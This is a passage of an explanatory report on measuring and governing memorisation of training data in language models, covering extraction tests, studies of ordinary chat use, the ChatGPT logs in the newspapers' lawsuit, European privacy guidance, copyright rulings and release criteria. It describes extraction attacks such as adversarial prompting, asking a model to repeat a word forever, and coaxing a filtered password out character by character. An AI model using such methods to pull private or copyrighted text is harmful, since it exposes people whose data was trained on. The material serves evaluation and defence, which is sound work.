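| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

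The last row is much higher than the 1.0% to 2.2% that the same outputs score on the standard prefix test, because this search counted a match with any document, anywhere in the output.

The models copied far less when prompted with whole sentences than with prefixes from their training data. But with no prompt, Comma and OLMo 3 copied more than they did with prefixes, and DFM Decoder copied about as much of its Danish data. DFM Decoder copied less of its English data without a prompt than with prefixes, because it mostly writes Danish when unprompted.

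Much of the text the models produced without a prompt was harmless. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs per model and setting, concentrating on the longest matches. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises and other code. For Comma, about half were licences and code, and many others were templated web pages. DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. When the researchers excluded everything that looked like code, OLMo 3's rate without a prompt fell from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% with prefixes.

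Boilerplate does not account for all of the copying, though. Comma still scored 6.6% without a prompt and 5.1% with prefixes when the count included only copied passages whose first 50 tokens occur once in the training data. A developer who tests only prefixes from a random sample of documents could therefore miss text that the model readily produces without a prompt.

The low rates for sentences also rise with repetition. When the researchers drew ten outputs for each everyday sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences led to a long copy at least once. Similar repetition can occur in a popular product even if no single user asks ten times, because thousands of people send similar requests.

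These results have limits. Users of a chat product cannot send the model an empty prompt, because the software wraps every message in instructions and markers. The researchers tested only base models, and they warn that chat training could change the rates in either direction. They did not test requests that name a document or its author without quoting it, though such requests are common. They also had no matched comparison for long passages. They found no 50-token run from the prompt sentences in the training data, but most of those sentences were shorter than 50 tokens.

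### The propensity score

To compare the two kinds of test, the PropMe researchers divide the rate in ordinary use by the sum of both rates:

propensity score = rate without extraction prompts ÷ (rate without extraction prompts + rate with extraction prompts)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.5 when the model copies equally often in both settings, and lower when it copies more under attack. If the model copies in neither setting, the researchers set the score to 0. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For the same model with everyday sentences, it is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08.

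The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it can mislead anyone who reads it without the rates themselves. Suppose a model copies training text in 0.1% of ordinary outputs and 10% of outputs under attack, which gives a score of 0.01. The developer removes duplicates from the data and retrains, and the rate under attack falls to 0.1% while the ordinary rate stays the same. The score rises to 0.5, which makes the model look 50 times worse, although it now leaks less under attack and the same amount in ordinary use.

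Small rates also make the score unstable. The score is 0.33 both for rates of 0.2% and 0.4% and for rates of 2% and 4%. Raising the first rate by a tenth of a percentage point increases the score to 0.43 for the smaller pair, but only to 0.34 for the larger pair.

The score also depends on which outputs are counted. When the researchers counted any output that appeared in full in the training data, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 on English data with everyday sentences as prompts, which would suggest that ordinary prompts are more dangerous than an attack. Most of those outputs were short phrases such as "Thank you!". When the researchers required at least 50 tokens, the score dropped to 0. They therefore report both underlying rates beside every score, and anyone deciding on a release should look at those rates first.

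### Ordinary requests to chat models

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog, a film review or a tutorial. The companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers compared the replies with 10 terabytes of public web text. They measured how much of each reply lay in runs of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in that web text, after discounting text that the model could have copied from the request.

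On average, between 7% and 15% of the text consisted of reproduced runs of 50 characters. That threshold is much looser than the usual 50 tokens, which is 150 to 200 characters. Some of the runs were distinctive, but others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the 15% is not a memorisation rate.

Two comparisons suggest that memorisation accounts for some of the overlap. In the first, the researchers collected people's responses to similar requests, all posted after the models' training had ended. More than half of these texts had no overlap. Human film reviews averaged over 7%, but largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped most, 122 were copies of older reviews. In the second comparison, the models wrote news stories about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of training as for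 later ones.

About 2.5% of replies contained a run of 100 characters from the web, but only about 0.01% contained a run of 1,000. One Claude model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and another reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Requests for factual writing produced at least three times as much overlap as requests for creative writing, and code was common among the longest copies. A programmer who pastes such code into a product could break its licence without knowing that someone else wrote it.

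Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, although with older models. An instruction not to reproduce existing text cut the average overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to 6%. Even with this instruction, some models occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters in a row. An evaluator who reports only the average overlap would therefore overstate how well the instruction prevents copying.

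### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest body of evidence on real use comes from a lawsuit. The New York Times and four other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports that the company's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, depending on the publisher, and the longest verbatim passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words. The shorter is below the 50-token minimum of the standard test.

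Even at a rate of 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The estimate rests on only 24 cases, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 770 to 1,800. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, there would be about 1,200 copies a day.

The count also covers only the publishers' articles, about 10.8 million, and leaves out books, code, personal data and every other newspaper. This may help explain why Aerni and colleagues found copies of 1,000 characters in about one reply in 10,000, some 80 times the rate in the lawsuit. They compared the replies with the public web, a much larger body of text, and their requests were not a random sample of what people ask.

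The rate of copying per conversation depends on what the conversations are about, and most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about old news stories. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. If all 24 copies are among the remaining conversations, of which there are fewer than 2,000, the rate within that group is at least 1.2%, which is 10,000 times the published rate. This probably overestimates the rate for people who ask about the news, because a conversation in which ChatGPT copies an article is clearly related to the claims, while one that discusses the same events in fresh words may not be.

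The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations it should have kept, replaced about 10% of those selected for the sample, and blacked out so much text that searches became unreliable. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. These are accusations by one side. Even if the missing 10% had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the expert would have found about 46 copies instead of 24, and the overall rate would still be tiny. Blacked-out text is harder to allow for, since it could hide copies in any conversation.

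The publishers also say that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up on the web. This matters for their legal claims but less for measuring memorisation. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that a product can copy an article it has just fetched without having memorised it, and copies from the web look the same as copies from memory. Anyone using conversation logs to measure memorisation needs to separate the two, for example by excluding conversations in which the product used the web.

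### Why deliberate tests gave larger numbers

Both sides also tested the models directly. The results, as OpenAI reports them, look very different from the count in the logs:

| Test | Intent | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million conversations | Whatever users wanted | ChatGPT | 24 conversations with a verbatim copy |
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 random articles | Asking about an article | The GPT models in the lawsuit | No copies in more than 68,000 outputs |
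| OpenAI's adversarial prompts for 19 random articles | Extraction | The GPT models in the lawsuit | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| The publishers' 250 million prompts | Extraction | Non-public models and special settings | Some text from under 2.6% of articles |

The first row counts conversations and the last counts articles, so dividing one percentage by the other would be meaningless. The intent and the system also differ. The publishers' experts used models the public cannot use, with settings available only through OpenAI's API, so their result cannot show what an ordinary customer could have obtained from ChatGPT.

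OpenAI presents the publishers' result as small, and by some measures it is. When the experts recovered text from an article, they got less than 4.4% of it on average, which would be under 44 words of a 1,000-word story. But the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles. If the models reproduced part of 2.6% of those, that would be about 157,000 articles, and a few could have been reproduced almost in full despite the low average.

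The 250 million prompts also average only about 23 for each of the 10.8 million articles, whereas Cooper and colleagues allowed an attacker 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the articles may not have been in the training data. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend that only 6.3 million of them were used in training. Including articles that weren't would lower the share recovered, however much the models had memorised.

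OpenAI's own tests used small samples for the conclusion they support. By the rule of three, finding no copies for 710 random articles is consistent with as many as 0.4% of all the articles being reproduced under the same prompts. The sample of 19 is even weaker evidence. If the models had memorised 2.6% of the articles, a random sample of 19 would have a 61% chance of including no memorised articles.

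As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on whose account to accept, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Which result should govern a release

The argument for relying on ordinary use is that it shows how a product affects its users and the people whose text it was trained on. OpenAI describes the adversarial prompts in its own study as techniques that "no ordinary user would conceive of, let alone deploy". Someone who already has half of a news article, as a prefix test assumes, can usually find the rest more easily elsewhere. In practice, a developer who had to prevent all extraction could never release anything, because more prompts and better attacks nearly always recover more text.

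The argument for relying on extraction is that one determined attacker can seriously harm a person whose private details are in the training data, even if ordinary users rarely see those details. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, the PropMe paper, agrees that extraction tests remain necessary and says that a low score on its own propensity measure is no evidence that a particular document is safe.

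Neither result can replace the other, because they are relevant to different harms. The damage from accidental plagiarism, or from a chatbot that takes readers away from a newspaper, grows with the number of copies people receive, so the result from ordinary use is the better guide. A single disclosure of a password or a medical record may be enough to cause harm, so there the decision should rest on the extraction result. That result should also count for more if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer then can't control how people use them.

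Ordinary use is also harder to measure before a first release, because no logs exist. An evaluator has to simulate users, and rare copying is hard to find that way. At the rate in the ChatGPT logs, a test would need about 2.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one copy. The 10,000 outputs that PropMe used for each setting would almost certainly contain none.

Concentrating on risky requests reduces the number of conversations an evaluator has to simulate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of conversations ask for a news story, that one in 10,000 of those replies copies an article, and that no other conversation does. The overall rate is then one per million. To have a 95% chance of seeing a copy, an evaluator would need about 3 million conversations if they simulated every kind, but only about 30,000 if they simulated just the requests for news stories. They could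 then multiply the rate in those 30,000 by 1% to estimate the overall rate.

The evaluator still has to know that 1% of conversations ask for news. A company with an existing product can count them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations by June 2023. A company without one can start with an estimate from public collections, such as the two that Aerni and colleagues used, and then correct it with logs from a limited release, since people may use its product differently.

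## What regulators and courts treat as low enough risk

European data protection authorities and courts in Germany, England and the United States have considered the legal consequences when a model retains its training data. None has set a maximum extraction rate, a number of extraction attempts a model must withstand or a permitted length of copied text. They use words such as "insignificant" instead, so an evaluator has to work out which measurements are relevant.

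### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), such a model is not always anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case.

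A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of somebody extracting the data of any person in its training set directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of somebody obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

The EDPB asks for metrics but does not name any, so matching its wording to measurements takes some interpretation:

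| Part of the test | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|
| Direct extraction, including probabilistic extraction | Generation probability of each personal detail, calculated from the weights with no filters |
| Obtaining data from queries, intentionally or not | Extraction rate under attack, and how often personal data appear in ordinary use |
| Any person in the training data | The result for the most exposed person, not the average |
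| Means reasonably likely to be used | Query budget, cost, time and what the attacker already knows |
| The developer or anyone else | Separate results for staff, customers and outsiders who obtain the weights |
| Insignificant | No number set |

The third row is especially hard to satisfy because a low average is not enough. Suppose a developer picks a million people at random from the 100 million in its training data, tries to extract their details and gets nothing. By the rule of three, up to 300 of the 100 million could still have extractable details.

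The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the court considered the risk of identification insignificant if identifying the person was illegal, or practically impossible because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. This suggests considering what an attack would cost. At the batch prices used earlier for query budgets, a 95% chance of extracting a detail with a generation probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ costs about $75, which is hardly disproportionate for someone's medical record. At a probability of 10⁻¹², it would cost more than $2 billion, which would surely be disproportionate if no cheaper attack existed. The EDPB has not said what cost between these two amounts would be high enough.

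Authorities may also accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, which strangers can attack in ways the developer did not foresee. But the EDPB wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model and unintended disclosure of the model, so a developer that hosts its model cannot rely only on tests of the finished product.

Tests for copied text are not enough on their own, because the EDPB's list of attacks also includes membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, explains in its call for companies to test an auditing tool, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), that models tend to be unusually confident about records they were trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that somebody's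 record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis, even if the model never reproduced any of the record.

Passing a test is evidence that a model resists only the attacks included in that test. The EDPB therefore expects developers to document who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer breached the GDPR's accountability rules, even if nobody has extracted anything.

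A model that fails the test is not banned, but the GDPR applies to it. The developer therefore needs a legal basis for using the data, must inform people and respect their rights, and must keep the model secure.

### The French procedure

In July 2025, the CNIL announced a procedure for applying the opinion (CNIL, 2025). The current English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), requires every developer that trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model.

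The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. The absence of these signs does not prove that the model is anonymous. The CNIL says, for example, that a large language model trained on unaltered text from the internet would need attack tests.

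The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, the developer may stop, but it must then assume that every type of personal data in the training set is just as easy to extract. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which pseudonyms replace patients' names. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. If the hospital stops there, it has to treat the medical reports as equally exposed. If it continues with harder attacks, it may be able to show that the reports are better protected, and the safeguards it needs will depend on the result.

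The CNIL also treats a model separately from a product built on it. A company can put a model that is not anonymous inside a system that limits access, filters outputs and prevents users from reaching the weights. The GDPR still applies to the model, but may not apply to use of the system if attack tests show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. Restricting access helps but may not be enough, and contracts that forbid misuse do not replace technical protection.

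A conclusion that a model is anonymous can also become outdated as extraction methods improve, so the CNIL recommends regular checks. If somebody extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model. But a developer that tested and documented its model properly may not be liable for an attack nobody could have foreseen.

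Smaller companies may struggle to run these tests because the research is scattered and much of the published code is experimental. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a shared auditing tool with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research programme led by the institute Inria. Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026) reports that the partners published the first version on December 7, 2026.

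PANAME is an open-source library that covers each stage of an audit, from connecting to a model to producing the final report. It can test models with or without access to their internals, and its attacks include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. About thirty companies tried it before release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, and the partners stress that a clean result does not rule out leaks. A shared tool should make results easier to compare, but the CNIL's guidance still gives no numerical threshold for judging them.

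### The proposed new definition of personal data

For part of 2026, it seemed possible that the EU would change the legal test. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The lawyer Millendorf explains that it would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Whether information counted as personal data would then have depended on who held it and whether that holder could reasonably identify the person.

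The EDPB's test covers what the developer or anyone else could do. Counting only the holder's own means could have changed the status of many models. A hosted model might have been personal data for its developer, which has the weights and the training set, but not for a customer with limited access.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the change. According to the privacy association IAPP, a draft dated February 20, 2026 removed the new definition. A compromise text from May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council settled its position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data. The Council still has to negotiate with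 the European Parliament and the Commission, so the final text could differ. For now, developers should use the EDPB's test as it stands.

### The EU code's commitment on outputs

Memorisation raises the questions of whether a model's output infringes copyright and whether the model itself is an unlawful copy. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses the first question. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

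Providers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.

The code sets no maximum rate of copying, does not specify what kind of attacker to assume and requires no particular test. A developer could support its case with results from ordinary use and from attacks, but the commitment does not specify how much weight each should carry. The commitment applies whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A filter in the developer's own chatbot would therefore do little to meet the commitment if other companies run the model without that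 filter.

### Two European rulings on the model itself

Two courts addressed the second question within days of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence. It held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though they store them only as numerical parameters, and that both those copies and the outputs infringed copyright. Lemley and Cooper reported in 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

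The attacker was in effect an ordinary user who asked for a song's lyrics. Simple requests were enough to extract them, so the court did not need to decide how many attempts would be too many. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on memorised text that takes a million attempts to extract.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs under English law. The judge disagreed, finding that the model's weights did not store the photographs and that any one training image had only a limited effect on the weights. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

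The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. In Munich, the outputs matched particular songs, which is direct evidence of memorisation. The English court's finding that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs does not show that a language model cannot store a song.

### Whether a copy must be easy to extract

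No US court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, according to Lemley and Cooper. Courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted works. In 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, a US exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

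Extraction mattered in both cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge noted that even adversarial prompts had produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies. Neither judge set a limit that other developers could rely on. The 50-word figure covered only the plaintiffs' books, and an author whose novel Llama had memorised could have presented very different evidence. By early November 2026, the court in the newspapers' case against OpenAI had not ruled on whether the low rate of copying in ChatGPT's logs helps the company.

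Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. They start from the Copyright Act, under which a copy is a physical object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A computer file qualifies, even though it looks nothing like a book. But the object must store the work, not just be able to produce it. Microsoft Word doesn't contain every novel just because somebody could type any novel into it.

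Microsoft Word differs from a computer file containing a book in how much the user has to supply to produce the text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter* from a few opening words and would do so again under the same procedure, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model. The same procedure on *Sandman Slim* produced a different story, and they see no meaningful legal copy of that book in the model.

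The hard cases lie in between, such as a model that reproduces a passage once in 1,000 attempts and writes something else the other 999 times. Lemley and Cooper argue that nobody would say the model already stores those 999 other texts, since it could generate more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Treating the one infringing text differently seems inconsistent, so they conclude that the model probably holds only the ingredients for a copy.

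They acknowledge a weakness in this argument. The passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other texts has a probability of one in 100 million. The passage would then be 100,000 times as probable as any of the others, which is hard to explain unless the model memorised it. If no other continuation is as probable, beam search may also return the passage every time, so extraction could be easy after all.

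Others hold that encoding a work in the weights is enough to make a copy. The US Copyright Office reasoned in 2025 that the weights are stored in a physical medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this. Cooper and Grimmelmann had earlier argued that if a model can generate long passages of a book, at least those passages must be in the model.

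The encoding view has some support in existing law. A compressed music file counts as a copy even though nobody can listen to it without software, and an unlawful copy can infringe even if nobody looks at it. Under the "straightforward" test, unchanged weights could become a copy because somebody invents a better extraction method, an odd result that the encoding view avoids. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change as extraction methods improve.

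But the encoding view could make developers liable for text that nobody can realistically obtain, such as the passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a generation probability just above 10⁻²¹. Lemley and Cooper would prefer liability to depend only on infringing output, but they doubt that current US law allows this. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

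Even if a court finds a copy in a model, the developer may not be liable. Lemley and Cooper suggest that judges could treat a copy that is very hard to extract as too trivial to infringe, although no court has yet applied that rule to a model. The developer could also argue that the stored copy is fair use, as it would for the copies it made during training.

### One model under five standards

Suppose a developer hosts a chat model with an average memorisation rate of 0.01%. The model has memorised a private phone number in its weights and produces it in 1% of attempts when given the owner's name. It has also memorised a chapter of a novel, and its probability of generating each 50-token passage is about 10⁻⁸. Comparable text that it was not trained on has a far lower probability, but beam search does not recover the chapter. The product's filter blocked both the number and the chapter in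 every test.

| Standard | Relevant result | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB's test of the model | About 300 attempts extract the phone number from the weights | Fails, so the GDPR applies to the model |
| CNIL's test of the product | The filter blocked the phone number | May pass, if the filter withstands realistic attacks |
| EU code's commitment on outputs | The filter blocked the chapter | Probably met |
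| Copyright, if encoding is enough | The weights have memorised the chapter | The model contains a copy |
| Copyright, if extraction must be straightforward | Each passage takes about 300 million attempts | The model probably contains no copy |

The outcomes for these invented results would change if the developer published the weights. Anyone could then run the model without the filter, so the product test would no longer protect the owner of the phone number. The developer would also need another safeguard to meet the code's commitment. A cheaper way to extract the chapter could reverse the last outcome without any change to the model. The average rate of 0.01% does not determine the outcome under any of the five standards.

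## From measurements to a release decision

A developer who has measured memorisation still has to decide whether to release the model. The usual argument is that the measured risk is low, so release is safe. It rests on five premises:

1. The tested text includes the text that matters.
2. The definition of a match counts every harmful copy.
3. The simulated attacker is as capable as real ones.
4. The tested system is the one that the developer will release.
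5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

If any of these is false, the measurement can be accurate and the release can still do harm.

### Testing the premises

A random sample of the training data will probably include none of the rare passages that would do the most harm, so it is poor evidence that the test covered the right text. The developer can search the data for secrets, such as passwords and medical details, and test all those it finds, but the search will miss some. To estimate how many, the developer can have people read a random sample of documents. If they find 200 secrets and the search flagged only 180 of them, it misses about 10%. If the search found 40,000 secrets in the full data, roughly 4,400 more would then go untested.

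The definition of a match can miss harmful outputs even when the sample is right. A model can do harm without copying 50 tokens, for example by disclosing a diagnosis in new words or spelling out a phone number. To test the definition, reviewers can collect outputs they consider harmful copies, including altered ones, and count how many it catches. If it catches 150 out of 200, a low count of matches may leave out a quarter of the harmful outputs.

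Real attackers may also do better than simulated ones. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge studying a relatively benign attacker, who can reach the model only through the provider's interface and has little other information. ChatGPT looked far more private than earlier models until somebody asked it to repeat a word forever. A developer can hire an independent team to attack the model on a fixed budget and compare what the team extracts with the results of the standard test.

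A matched comparison gives some idea of what attacks that don't exist yet might recover. For *The Da Vinci Code*, this comparison showed that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised far more of the book than 100,000 attempts per passage would extract.

Developers often keep changing a model after testing it. They should therefore test the exact weights or product version they will release, along with a fine-tuned copy if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. They should repeat these tests after any change.

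No measurement can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer benefits from the release, while much of the risk falls on people whose text is in the training data and who had no say. A developer can only partly answer this objection, by stating before testing how much risk it will accept for each kind of text, giving its reasons, and letting somebody with no stake in the release review them.

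### The case for a common pass mark

Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe the number of attempts (n) or the chance of success (p), because how much extraction risk is tolerable depends on the text. They consider this an advantage, since developers can fit the numbers to each context. Cooper and colleagues chose their budget of 100,000 attempts as an illustration, not as a standard.

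The freedom to choose the number of attempts becomes a weakness when developers use the measure to approve their own products. Suppose a developer finds a password with a generation probability of one in a million. An attacker has a 1% chance of extracting it in 10,000 attempts and a 63% chance in a million. A common pass mark would stop the developer from choosing whichever number of attempts made the model look safer. It would also let customers and regulators compare models, and small companies would not have to devise their own standards.

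It is hard to find a pass mark worth adopting. If it were an average memorisation rate of 0.1%, Gemma 2 would have passed and Llama 3 8B would have failed, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Google and Meta tested different samples in different ways. A developer could pass more easily by sampling text that models rarely memorise. Any fixed number would also offer less protection as attacks improved.

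A common procedure seems more promising than a single number. All developers would test the same kinds of text against the same simulated attackers and publish a separate limit for each kind of text. A shared limit might then work for a narrow class such as payment card numbers, where a leak does about the same harm whichever model it comes from.

### Setting limits by severity

How strict a limit should be depends on how much harm one disclosure does, how hard an attacker would try to obtain the text, and whether the attacker could tell when they had succeeded. A blackmailer might spend months trying to extract one person's medical record. Few people would make 100,000 attempts at a paragraph of a novel they could buy, and nobody needs to attack a model to get the text of a software licence. The developer can sort the training text into classes by these factors, then choose a simulated attacker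 and a limit for each class.

The developer should write down its release criteria before it sees any results, because otherwise it can adjust the budget, the definition of a match or the sample until the model passes. The plan should also state what will happen if the model fails.

When the developer tests a sample, it should compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, not with the measured rate. Suppose the limit is one match per 100,000 passages, and a sample of 300,000 produces one match. The measured rate of one in 300,000 is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about one in 63,000, so the true rate could well be too high. The model should fail because the developer has not shown that it meets the limit.

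With 300,000 samples, the model passes only if there are no matches, so a good model with a true rate of one in a million still has a 26% chance of failing. A sample of a million passages would be fairer, because the upper limit stays below one in 100,000 with up to four matches. The good model would then pass more than 99% of the time, and a model whose true rate is one in 100,000 would still have less than a 5% chance of passing.

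### An imagined open-weight release

The following example is an illustration with invented results. A developer wants to publish the weights of a language model that it trained with a method for suppressing memorisation. Before testing, it sets these limits:

| Class of text | What the developer tests | Assumed attacker | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | All 40,000 that it found in the training data | A million attempts at each secret | Less than a 10% chance of extraction |
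| Named works | 500 complete books | 100,000 attempts at each 50-token passage | Extractable passages cover at most 1% of any book |
| General text | 300,000 random passages | One attempt with greedy decoding | 95% upper limit below one match in 100,000 |

For secrets, the formula that links attempts to generation probability converts the limit to p_z < 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. The developer can calculate each secret's probability directly, so there is no sampling error. Of the 40,000 secrets, 12 do not meet the limit. The worst is a password with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which an attacker has a 98% chance of extracting in a million attempts.

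This limit does not suit very short secrets. A model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a random six-digit code that was not in its training data, so the code would exceed the limit without being memorised. For such codes, the developer should check whether the model gives the true code a higher probability than codes that were not in the data.

The developer also has to state whether it assumes an attacker can make a million attempts at each secret or a million in total. If all 40,000 secrets scored just below the limit, an attacker who made a million attempts at each would extract about 4,000. With only a million attempts in total, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of extracting even one secret, however they divided the attempts. Anyone can run published weights on their own hardware, so the developer in this example assumes a million attempts at each secret and sets a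 further limit on the expected number of leaks.

For the books, a passage counts as extractable if the attacker has at least a 95% chance of getting it in 100,000 attempts, which requires a per-attempt probability p_z of at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The developer also counts near-copies and anything that a beam search recovers, since attackers will have the weights. It repeats the test with longer prefixes and keeps the highest coverage for each book. Three of the 500 books exceed 1% coverage, and the worst reaches 9%. Since even 1% of a novel can be one long unbroken passage, a careful developer would also limit the length of the longest extractable passage.

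The random passages produce no matches. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the memorisation rate is just below one in 100,000, so the model passes. The standard is demanding, because a model with a memorisation rate of 0.05% would produce about 150 matches in the same sample.

Under its own rules, the developer cannot publish the weights. A developer that looked only at averages would have released the model, because more than 99.9% of the secrets and 99.4% of the books met their limits and the random sample was clean.

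### The same model as a hosted product

Suppose the developer instead offers the model through its own service, without fine-tuning or access to token probabilities. It had set limits for this option before testing as well. Some conclusions change:

| Class of text | Published weights | Hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Fails, because 12 exceed the limit | Can pass if a filter reliably blocks those 12 |
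| Named works | Fails, because three books exceed the limit | One book still exceeds the limit, so the developer needs a filter for it |
| General text | Passes | Still passes, but the developer also needs a test of ordinary use |

The limit for secrets stays the same because a million attempts on the hosted model would cost only about $750 at the batch price used earlier for query budgets. The filter changes the conclusion because customers cannot remove it and the developer knows exactly which strings to block. The developer still has to test the filter against requests such as spelling the password backwards or giving it one character at a time.

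For books, the cost of repeated attempts matters more. Making 100,000 attempts at every passage of a 150,000-token novel would cost about $225,000. The developer therefore assumes 1,000 attempts per passage, which would cost $2,250. A passage now counts only if its generation probability is at least about 0.3%. In this example, only one of the three books reaches 1% coverage.

The weights are no safer than before, and European regulators would still assess both the weights and the product. But the developer can now correct a mistake for every customer at once.

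### After a failed test

The right response depends on what the model memorised and why. If the passages that failed the test occur many times in the training data, the developer can remove the duplicates, including near-copies, and retrain. If the model memorised a secret, the developer can delete it from the data or replace it with an invented one. These changes work best before the developer has paid for the full training run.

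Another option is to change the training method, for example by adding differential privacy. Editing the finished model takes less compute. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing some attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, and counting the memorised passages before and after. The count uses greedy decoding, so it could overstate the benefit by missing passages that repeated sampling would still extract.

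Adding filters or restricting access is quicker than retraining, but a developer that had planned to publish the weights could rely on these measures only if it hosted the model instead.

After any change, the developer should retest with fresh samples. If it removes the passages that failed and tests only those again, it learns nothing about similar passages that the first sample missed. It can't draw a fresh sample of secrets if it has already tested every one it found, but it can use new prompts and search the data again with a different method. It should also repeat the tests that the model passed, because retraining produces a different model.

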